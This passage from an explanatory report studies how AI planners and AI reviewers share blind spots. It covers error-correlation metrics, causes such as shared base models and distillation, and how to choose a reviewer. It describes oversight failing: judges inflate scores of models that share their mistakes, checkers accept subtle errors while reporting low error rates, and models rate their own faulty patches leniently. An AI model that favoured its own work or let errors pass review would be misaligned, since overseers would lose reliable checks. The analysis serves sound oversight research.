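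To see where the gains came from, the researchers also trained each large model on correct answers. When that version got a question wrong but the small teacher got it right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, compared with about 12% when both got it wrong. The small model had evidently passed on something that the large one lacked. This somewhat supports using a weaker but different reviewer, although learning from a model's answers differs from having it check a plan.

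The researchers sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured the CAPA between models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, both on MMLU-Pro and on a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. The trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and was steeper among post-trained models than among base models. If it continues, a better reviewer paired with a better planner will catch fewer of the planner's errors than the reviewer's own test results suggest.

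### Whether the trend has continued

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports the most direct test on recent models. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, judged which response was better in each of 400 pairs with a reference label. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five smaller open-weight judges were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. The correlation between the errors of a frontier judge and those of an open-weight one was 0.07.

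On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the three frontier judges lost most of their accuracy advantage over the open-weight judges (71% compared with 65%), but their errors were still much more correlated (0.60 compared with 0.29). Something other than accuracy may cause the frontier judges to make the same errors, but the experiment doesn't identify it.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far several models' responses drifted on 62 questions. The scores had an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster of models, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two high-fidelity models. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement between models rose over two years, but calls the trend suggestive because newer models also differed in size and in whether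 their weights were public. Agreement didn't rise among one vendor's models released over a few months. Unlike the leaderboard study, neither study counted errors against an answer key, so both are weaker evidence about shared mistakes.

On balance, frontier models do seem to share a large part of their measured errors. Whether those are all real errors is less clear.

### Wrong answer keys

When a question's answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. This distorts the results most for accurate models, because such questions make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

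Errors in a test's answer key can make more capable models appear to make more similar mistakes, even when their real errors are unrelated. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two models are both marked wrong on all of them. If each model also gets 20% of the other questions wrong, independently of the other model, the measured φ is 0.07. If each gets only 5% of them wrong, the measured φ rises to 0.28.

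Wrong labels could explain much of the frontier result. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges who were actually right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors, would appear to be right 91% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.51, close to the observed 0.56. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between one of these judges and one of the open-weight judges would be about 0.12, so the low correlation observed for mixed pairs doesn't rule out this explanation.

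*Agreement Overstates Evidence* checks how wrong labels affect its results. Reversing 1% to 10% of the labels at random moved the average correlation between judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. But the check used the paper's main panel of open-weight judges, which were right about 63% of the time, and wrong labels barely affect the correlation between judges that weak.

To catch faulty questions, people can check those on which both models were marked wrong, starting with the ones where the models gave the same answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined the 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in his sample failed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Agreement was lower on most of the 160, and Bradley considers faulty questions the exception.

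An audit in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of four models shared an error on four of 198 problems (2%) after exclusions, compared with 3% before. One of those four is debatable because the models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity per gram.

Statistics can reduce the number of questions that people need to check by hand. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of answers, then flags suspicious questions. Inspecting the flagged questions revealed some with no single best answer, as well as errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key that later benchmarks had copied. A person still has to check each flagged question before anyone deletes it, because a blind spot shared by all strong models could produce much the same pattern as a wrong answer key.

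### Hard questions

AI models also fail together because some questions are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three human forecasters from the most accurate tenth were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, when unrelated errors would have given 0.15%. In a statistical model that allowed for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy, forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than those with different training. In the same model, forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as those on different teams.

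*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found only slightly more similarity on the hardest ones, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole trend. In the study of frontier judges, adjusting for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight judges barely changed the average correlation, which was 0.465 before the adjustment and 0.467 after.

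Both checks used AI models to decide which questions were hard. If every model overlooked a consequence that people would spot easily, it would count as hard, and the adjustment for difficulty would remove from the measurement the kind of blind spot that matters for plan review. Human results on the same questions would be a better measure of difficulty. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* makes a rough comparison of this sort between the error correlations of its three forecasting models, which averaged 0.77, and typical values for people, which are 0.1 to 0.3.

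For numerical answers such as cost estimates, researchers can correlate the size and direction of the two models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did this for rough estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between different models. The models tended to be off in the same direction on the same items, so averaging their answers doesn't remove the shared error.

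A manager who wants to find out whether shared training causes shared errors has to control for difficulty. If the manager instead wants to know how much protection a reviewer gives, difficulty should not be controlled for, because the rural clinics lose their supply whether the closed road was hard for every model or only for two related ones. To compare candidate reviewers, the manager only needs to test them all on the same planner's misses. In every case, the manager should exclude apparent errors caused by wrong answer keys.

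### Few answer options

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, their answers always match if there are two options. With four options, they match a third of the time by chance, and with ten, a ninth. CAPA corrects for the number of options, but it treats all the wrong ones as equally tempting. In practice, one wrong option may look plausible and the others silly, so unrelated models would still choose the same one.

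Adding plausible answer options makes it less likely that two models will choose the same wrong one by chance. Another control is to compare the models' agreement with the wrong options people choose. Bradley's tests suggest a third, which is to show the models the options without the question. He gave GPT-4o only the answer options for nine questions, 1,200 times each, and it still strongly preferred certain options. If two models choose the same option even without the question, their agreement may come from the wording of the options rather than a shared false belief.

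A small excess over chance can also produce a large z-score if there are enough questions. Bradley reports a median z-score of 13 for how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer, or 13 standard deviations above chance. With ten options per question and 4,600 questions that both models got wrong, about the median in his data, a pair would reach that score by giving the same wrong answer only six percentage points more often than chance.

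### Free-text reviews

Two plan reviewers will rarely word the same problem identically, so someone has to compare their written reviews finding by finding and decide which entries describe the same problem. The all-or-nothing version of CAPA can count exact matches between short free-text answers and treat chance agreement on wrong answers as zero, but that doesn't work for a page of criticism.

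The rule for deciding whether two findings match should be set before anyone reads the reviews, because loose matching raises the overlap and strict matching lowers it. One reasonable rule is that two findings match if a manager who acted on either would fix the same problem. "No backup if the valley road closes" and "rural clinics depend on daily deliveries" probably describe the same problem, while "Transport risks need more attention" may be too vague to count as a match. If an AI model does the matching, people should check a sample of its decisions.

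The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) applies it to errors by dividing the number of documents that both models misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. Generative models had an average overlap of 0.63 in one of its tasks. In the four-option example, the overlap is 12 / (12 + 8 + 8), or 0.43, compared with 0.11 if the errors were unrelated.

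The result depends heavily on how many findings each reviewer lists. If one lists 5 and the other 50, the overlap can't exceed 0.10, even if the longer list contains all 5. It is clearer to report the share of each list that appears in the other, which in this case is 100% of the short list and 10% of the long one. Longer lists also overlap more by chance. If a plan has 100 possible problems to raise, two reviewers who each pick 10 at random will have an overlap of about 0.05, and two who each pick 50 will have about 0.33. For a real plan, nobody knows how many problems there are to raise, so there is no reliable way to subtract the overlap due to chance.

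Two reviewers can share blind spots even when their lists overlap little. One hospital reviewer might make ten points about refrigeration and the other ten about staffing, and neither might mention the clinics. Counting shared misses requires a list of consequences known to be in the plan. Suppose there are 20, and each reviewer reports 8, of which 4 are the same. The Jaccard overlap is 0.33 for the findings and 0.50 for the misses, while φ is only 0.17. The second reviewer misses 67% of the consequences the first missed (8 of 12), compared with 60% of all 20.

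A model rarely writes the same review twice, so some of the difference between two reviewers is variation from run to run. To account for this, one can run each reviewer several times and compare the overlap between models with the overlap between runs of the same model. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* reports agreement this way, finding that two models from rival laboratories agreed 75% as much as one of them agreed with itself. If two reviewers overlap about as much as two runs of either one, the second model adds little more variety than a second run of the first.

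## Tracing the shared origins of model errors

Measuring how often a planner and a reviewer miss the same things doesn't explain why, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the hospital's two systems overlook the closed road because they share a base model, a reviewer built on a different one may notice it. If they overlook it because hardly anyone has written about such roads, another AI model probably won't help, and the managers need someone who knows the clinics. Managers may also have to choose a reviewer before anyone has a record of what the planner misses. At that point, they have little evidence except what the two models were built from.

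### Which pairs of models share errors

Kim and colleagues looked for features that predict which models make the same mistakes. They used three datasets: answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and ratings by 20 models of how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. For the résumés, they rated 450 of the 1,800 pairings by hand and correlated the models' deviations from those ratings.

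When two models were both wrong on the Hugging Face questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average. Guessing would have given 12.7%, since most of those questions had ten options. On HELM, which has four options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by guessing.

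The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair adds to the agreement when the other recorded features stay the same:

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average models from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | no data | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

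The leaderboard columns show agreement when both models are wrong, and the résumé column shows the correlation between their errors. The first Hugging Face figure also assumes different architectures. The same-company effect for résumés is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

These results suggest that using models from different companies does little to keep them from making the same mistakes. On HELM, when two average models both answer incorrectly, they would give the same wrong answer about 62% of the time if they came from one company and about 60% if they came from different companies. Higher accuracy in both models has six times the effect of sharing a company, which is consistent with the finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Models of similar size also agreed more often.

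The résumé correlation of 0.65 probably overstates the problem. If the person who rated a résumé was unusually harsh, two models that rated it sensibly would both appear too generous, so oddities in the human ratings count as shared model errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but many got no second chance from 20 separate screenings.

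### Inflated scores and an unexplained pair

Kim and colleagues also had one model grade others, using its own answers as the answer key. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it has made the same mistake. Each judge therefore inflated the scores of less accurate models, particularly those from its own company or with its own architecture. It also marked down models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A plan reviewer could do the same, approving omissions it would also have made while objecting to a precaution whose purpose it fails to identify.

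Two near-identical models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers on only about four of those. Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and a Llama 3.1 text model agreed on 97% of their joint errors, as expected, since Meta built the vision model on a text model. The Google and Writer models agreed even more closely but have no publicly stated relationship. One might derive from the other, or the leaderboard might have recorded the same answers twice. The agreement alone isn't enough to tell which, but it is a good reason to ask both suppliers about it before pairing these models.

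### What the regression leaves open

The regression shows which features correlate with shared errors, but it doesn't establish that changing one of them would change the errors, because the models also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

Two models from one company may share a base model, training text, human raters and engineers, and the same-company figure combines all of these. The architecture figure also combines causes, because individuals made many of the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard by fine-tuning a large developer's base model. Two models with the same design therefore often started from the same trained network. Accuracy could be a proxy for other causes too, since the most accurate models may have learned from more of the same text, or their developers may have copied one another's methods.

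The recorded features account for 34% of the variation in agreement on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. The rest may have other causes. The effects may also be less certain than they look. The 349 Hugging Face models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model can affect hundreds of data points.

Some shared errors may come from the test itself. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Such groups would be expected if some models lacked knowledge that all the questions in a group required. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, and it depended mainly on one small Llama model. Within a single model, errors formed a pattern only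 when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. This last result may matter when one team writes the instructions for both a planner and a reviewer.

To isolate a cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in one respect only, and few have done so.

### The same base model

Two systems built on the same base model start post-training with identical parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Each system therefore keeps any weakness of the base model that its own post-training doesn't correct.

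The two Llama models are a clear example of the effect close ancestry can have. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test, though it is about attacks on safety training. It varied both the base model and the post-training data, and the base model had the larger influence on harmless prompts.

Outsiders can often identify the base model of an open model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of proprietary models often don't disclose the base model, and outsiders may not be able to tell from a company's product names whether two products share one. Unusually high agreement on wrong answers can lead outsiders to suspect that two models share a base model, as with the Google and Writer models.

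### Overlapping training text

Developers all draw on the public internet, so models with no common base model may still have been trained on much of the same text. If that text contains a popular mistake, many models will learn it. If it covers warehouse costs at length but hardly mentions rural road closures, many models will write about costs and omit the closures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests one explanation for the correlated forecasts of its three models, but doesn't test it. The models may all have learned the same stories about the world and the same estimates of how often things happen. Some of the forecasts were so close to 0 or 1 that the outcomes may have been in the models' training text.

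Open-ended requests provide more suggestive evidence, and they resemble the question "What could go wrong with this plan?" more closely than a multiple-choice test does. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They measured similarity by converting each answer into a long list of numbers and comparing the lists. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. In product descriptions for an iPhone case, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese developer, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising."

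Answers to unrelated requests are a very weak baseline for judging similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's answers exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained.

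The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the answers from 43 of the original models and found that 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many other ideas. That makes one main group, not two, but a reviewer that gives the river answer nine times out of ten would still be a poor source of unusual objections.

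However, people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people would do so today. The models may have learned a common human habit from their training text. If so, reviewers trained on the same text would tend to miss risks that people rarely write about. The scattered answers are mildly encouraging because they show that some models can produce less common ideas, even if they usually don't.

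Outsiders can seldom check how much training text two models share. Jiang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the similarities they found, because companies keep the details of training private. They suggest shared data sources or text written by other models as possible causes.

### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. This can pass a blind spot from one company's model to another's even if their base models have nothing in common. If the teacher wrote 10,000 logistics plans and none of them accounted for road closures, the student trains on 10,000 examples of finished plans with that omission. The same thing can happen by accident when developers train models on internet text, which now includes a great deal of AI writing.

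Removing bad examples before training is an incomplete safeguard. Developers can't filter for an omission they don't know about, and some experiments suggest that filtering can fail even for a known trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original subliminal learning experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a student model named owls as its favorite animal more often, although the training data never mentioned owls. This effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started from the same network. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also describes a shared base model as a condition for it.

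Blank and colleagues explain why ancestry matters. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which leaves faint traces in the numbers it generates. A student with the same internal layout can reproduce the numbers better by learning the same shift, which also changes its answers about animals. In a model with another layout, those traces don't correspond to the same idea. When the researchers applied a shift taken from an OLMo model to a Qwen model, Qwen's number sequences became harder to predict. Shifts did help prediction between two OLMo models with different post-training, so post-training evidently hadn't erased their common layout.

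Another experiment is closer to the hospital's summarizer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tested eight new training tasks, including summarizing. A preference for whales passed to the student through summaries almost every time, but a preference for giraffes didn't pass at all.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these results. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original network unchanged and training a small addition to it. When they trained the whole network, the effect disappeared. The effect also usually faded when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. In one setting, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned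 wolves in 50% of its answers with the same instructions and 13% without them. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA.

In these experiments, the student picked up a liking for an animal, which adds something to its answers. None of the experiments shows that a student can pick up a failure to consider a consequence from unrelated text. Imitating incomplete plans is a simpler way to pick up such a failure, and probably a more important one, although none of these studies measured it. Subliminal learning mostly strengthens the case against training a reviewer on the planner's outputs when both have the same base model.

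Outsiders usually can't tell that one model was distilled from another unless the developer discloses it. Identical phrases, like those for the iPhone case, may be a sign of distillation, but two models could also have learned them from the same advertisements.

### Similar post-training

After pretraining, developers often have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model scores the assistant's answers during further training. If raters at several companies prefer short, confident plans, their assistants may all learn to leave out unlikely problems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that such training could also give models similar habits in how confident they sound, but it does not test this.

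Reward models may narrow the range of answers further. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with scores from language models and reward models. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered several answers about equally good. If a reward model still scores one of those answers higher, assistants trained with it would give that answer more often than people's preferences justify. But part of the weaker match is probably statistical, because answers of about equal quality leave little difference for any score to track.

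Other findings suggest that post-training contributes to shared errors. Models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased, and this trend was steeper among post-trained models than among base models. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers. Neither finding shows that two companies' preference data cause their models to make the same omission. Testing this would require training identical base models on different raters' preferences, and outsiders can rarely find out who the raters were.

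### Similar architecture

A network's architecture is its design, including how many layers it has, how they connect, and how it combines information from different parts of a text. Nearly all current language models use some version of the transformer architecture, so they might make errors on the same tasks, such as connecting a road on page 3 of a plan with a clinic on page 31.

The evidence for architecture as a separate cause is weak, because the effect of 7.6 percentage points in Kim and colleagues' regression may come largely from shared base models. Kim and colleagues also mention research in which networks of different designs developed similar internal patterns, which they suggest might explain shared errors. Two networks can organize ideas in similar ways without storing them in the same place, so the mismatch that Blank and colleagues found between OLMo's internal shifts and Qwen's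 number sequences does not necessarily contradict this explanation.

Architecture is one of the easier causes of shared errors to investigate, because outsiders can look it up for open models. But it is probably not one of the more useful, because a manager who ruled out transformers would have few capable reviewers to choose from.

### Hard cases

Two unrelated models can miss the same consequence because it is hard to see. An outsider can investigate this without information from the supplier by asking people and other unrelated models to review the same plan. If experienced logistics staff find the closed road quickly and every AI system misses it, the models probably share a weakness. If the staff miss it too, the case may be hard or require local knowledge.

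### Training a planner to satisfy its reviewer

A planner and a reviewer can also come to share misses because a developer used the reviewer to train the planner. Suppose a planner misses 100 out of 1,000 consequences and its reviewer catches 70 of those misses. The developer trains the planner on the reviewer's objections until it no longer makes those 70 mistakes. If nothing else changes, the planner now misses only the 30 consequences that the reviewer also misses, so the conditional miss rate rises from 30% to 100%. The planner is much better, but the reviewer no longer catches any of its misses, and the same 30 consequences get past both systems as before.

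Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied this kind of training in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. In their set-up, a cheap model answers questions, and a second model, the checker, reviews the answers without seeing the answer key. When the checker rejects an answer, a stronger model writes a replacement, which is used to train the cheap model. Wrong answers that the checker accepts add nothing to the training material.

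The researchers started with real language models, but training never improved them, so they used a simulation with a small classifier to test their theory of what successful training would do. At the start, the classifier was wrong 43.8% of the time and the checker accepted 76% of its errors, so 33% of all answers were wrong but accepted. After eight rounds of training, that share was still 25%, while the checker's own estimate of the remaining errors was under 5%.

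The simulation supports a weaker version of the argument than the arithmetic above. The share of the classifier's errors that the checker accepted rose only from 76% to about 82%, because learning from the rejected answers also fixed many errors that the checker couldn't detect. A classifier trained with a perfect checker under the same rule had an error rate only 2.1 percentage points lower. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation in which the checker has a fixed blind area almost automatically leaves some error. Real blind spots would shift as the planner's errors changed.

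In the tests with real language models, every training attempt made the small Qwen models worse at mathematics, so the researchers never observed a model that improved while keeping the errors its checker couldn't detect. In one run, the true share of wrong answers delivered to users varied between 14% and 32%, while the checker's estimate stayed near 3%. Another run might follow a different course, but the gap is large.

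Two other measurements required no training. As the checker, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from one 28 times larger. The researchers think that better models make subtler errors. If so, upgrading the planner could weaken a review even when the planner and reviewer are unrelated. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 reduced the share of accepted errors from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong, so about one in five of the answers it rejected was correct.

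All these tests used mathematics problems with known answers and measured wrong answers rather than omissions, so they don't establish how much this kind of training harms plan review. The mechanism is still hard to dispute, because a planner can't learn from a reviewer's objections about consequences the reviewer never raises. Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a research planner on scores from a frozen copy of its own model, so that copy would be an especially doubtful choice for a final check on the planner's work.

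### Questions to ask a supplier

Some information about models' origins is public. Kim and colleagues could look up the architecture and number of parameters for the open models on Hugging Face, but not consistently for the models on HELM or in the résumé test, many of which are proprietary. Even a customer who fine-tunes a model may know little about how the fine-tuning works. Nief and colleagues concentrated on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

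A manager can put these questions to the supplier of a planner, a reviewer or both:

| Question | Is the answer usually public? |
|---|---|
| Which base model, and which version of it, does each system use? | Often for open models, often not for proprietary ones |
| What text did each base model learn from, and up to what date? | Rarely in enough detail to compare two models |
| Did either system learn from the other's outputs, or did both learn from a third model's? | Seldom for proprietary models |
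| Did the same raters, preference data or reward model shape both systems? | Seldom |
| Did the reviewer, or a close relative of it, score the planner's work during training? | Seldom |
| Do both systems receive the same instructions or worked examples? | No, but a customer who writes the prompts can check |
| Will the supplier announce any change to either model? | Sometimes, but a contract can require it |

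A supplier that says only that different companies made the systems hasn't answered any of these questions. If it licenses a model from another developer, it may be unable to answer, and the manager should then ask for that developer's name. A supplier that won't disclose the models' ancestry may still let the customer run both systems on the same set of plans that are known to leave out consequences. This would show how often both systems fail on the same plan.

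## Choosing an AI reviewer: same model or another family

A hospital group that wants a single AI reviewer for its warehouse plan has four options. The planner can check its own work in the same session. The same model can do a fresh-session review, reading the plan without the conversation that produced it. The group can also use another model from the planner's family, or pay for a cross-family review by a model from a different family.

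### The case for each option

A planner that reviews its own plan already has the request, the budget limits and the alternatives that the managers turned down, so it is less likely than an outsider to raise questions they have already settled. It is also the cheapest reviewer to run, because the system can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

A reviewer that uses the same model in a fresh session is as capable as the planner, requires no new supplier and is less anchored to the planner's earlier reasoning. A model that left the clinics out of its draft may still identify the omission when instructed to look for problems.

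Another model from the planner's family is often the easiest reviewer to buy. The hospital group may already have a contract with the developer and permission to send it confidential documents. If the planner is a small model, a larger relative may also detect consequences that are too complicated for the planner. But the planner and reviewer may share a base model, training text or both.

A reviewer from another model family is the most likely to have different blind spots from the planner. Using one usually requires a second supplier, and gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge may cause false alarms.

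One could also argue that managers should buy the most capable reviewer they can afford, whatever its model family. A weak reviewer misses most flaws no matter which model wrote the plan. Capability is also easier to check in advance than independence, and models from different families often make the same mistakes. A weaker but independent reviewer can catch more of the flaws the planner missed than a stronger reviewer can, but only if the stronger reviewer's errors are correlated enough with the planner's.

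### What a new session changes

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automated tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ratings give 1.

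When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated each patch later in the conversation that had produced it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. It fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones.

The drop depended on whether the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn. GPT-5 could recognize its faulty patches in a new conversation, so missing knowledge didn't cause the drop. Being told who wrote the patch didn't cause it either. In a related test on insecure patches, telling a model who the author was usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving one model more time to reason about insecure patches didn't consistently reduce the bias.

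Song, by contrast, found only a small difference between same-session and fresh-session review, which could be due to chance. The two results may be compatible. In Song's experiment, the document was pasted into a new message and contained errors that weren't in the version the model had written. In Khullar and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 was judging its own mistakes, and they found that the bias often disappeared when a model judged someone else's work. An honest omission is the planner's own mistake, so in this respect plan review is closer to their experiment than to Song's.

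A new session seems to make a model stricter without giving it different blind spots. In Song's data, the errors found by a same-session review and a fresh-session review had an average Jaccard overlap of 60%. Two fresh-session reviews overlapped by 52%, so changing the session didn't visibly affect which errors the model noticed.

### Song's comparison of ten set-ups

Song studied when a second model helps, reusing the 30 documents and 150 planted errors from the earlier test of new sessions. The documents, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, were ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Ten review set-ups each examined every document three times, for a total of 900 sessions. Six set-ups used outside models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash.

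| Reviewer | Has the original request? | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, new session | No | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | Yes | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 24.0% |
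| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | Yes | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | Yes | 22.7% | 21.7% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over the fresh-session review was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't prove that the two are equally good. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no advantage over Claude, despite coming from a different model family.

The outside model looked more useful as a second reviewer than another fresh session did. In the main comparison, one fresh-session review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-session reviews found 64 (42.7%). The difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

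These figures give a rough conditional miss rate if Claude's first review stands in for the planner. That review found 56 errors and missed 94. GPT-5.4 found 29 of those 94, so it missed 69% of what Claude had missed, compared with 57% of all the errors. The other fresh-session review found only 8 of the 94, so it missed 91%.

But the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.4 added more because its review was more independent or because it was the better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. Luck also affected the main comparison. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison used the run that found 56. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh-session reviews found between 30.0%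 and 42.7%.

The best reviewer also depended on the type of document. For code, the fresh-session review had an F1 of 40.7%, higher than every outside set-up. For tutorials, all six outside set-ups scored higher than all four Claude set-ups. A warehouse plan is probably more like a tutorial than code, but that is a weak reason to expect the same result.

The results by type of error suggest that a reviewer from another family can still miss most omissions. GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors, and Claude's fresh-session review found 48%. For missing functions, the figures were 21% and 19%. The gap between the two reviewers was larger for errors about operating conditions (26% and 13%), which may be the closest match to a road that closes in winter, but GPT-5.4 still missed about three-quarters of these errors. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

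Outside reviewers raised some false alarms of their own. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of those, the reviewer had claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. A hospital reviewer with outdated information could similarly object to a drug or a refrigerated van that does exist.

The study has serious weaknesses. It has a single author, and the earlier papers it draws on were not peer reviewed. The 360 sessions with Claude have no raw output, so nobody can verify what the model wrote. Song excluded one of the runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. The automatic scoring could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and it might undercount findings in English, the language of many of Claude's reviews. Claude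 also planted the errors that it later reviewed.

Song checked another set of published results and found almost no benefit from mixing models (0.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2). So the main experiment is a reason to try a capable outside reviewer, but it doesn't establish that independence caused the gain. It also didn't test same-family review, because it included no other Claude model.

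### Models that check solutions

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including school mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. A solver model wrote a solution, and a verifier model marked it correct or incorrect. They compared three kinds of verifier: the solver itself, another model in its family and a model from a different family.

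Their main measure supposes that the solver keeps producing solutions until the verifier accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 54 correct and 24 wrong ones. About 69% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 9 percentage points over the solver alone. If the verifier accepted only 30% of the wrong solutions, the gain would be 22 points.

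For this kind of task, the conditional miss rate is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. It is a better guide than verifier gain when the planners differ, because gain also depends on how often the solver is right. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, the verifier that accepts 60% of wrong solutions would have a gain of less than 2 points, although it would still be just as likely to accept a wrong solution.

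Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models checked their own solutions and the largest when the verifier came from another family. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their relatives, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. If that pattern holds for plans, upgrading a model that both writes plans and reviews them in a fresh session could mean that the review catches a smaller share of the remaining errors.

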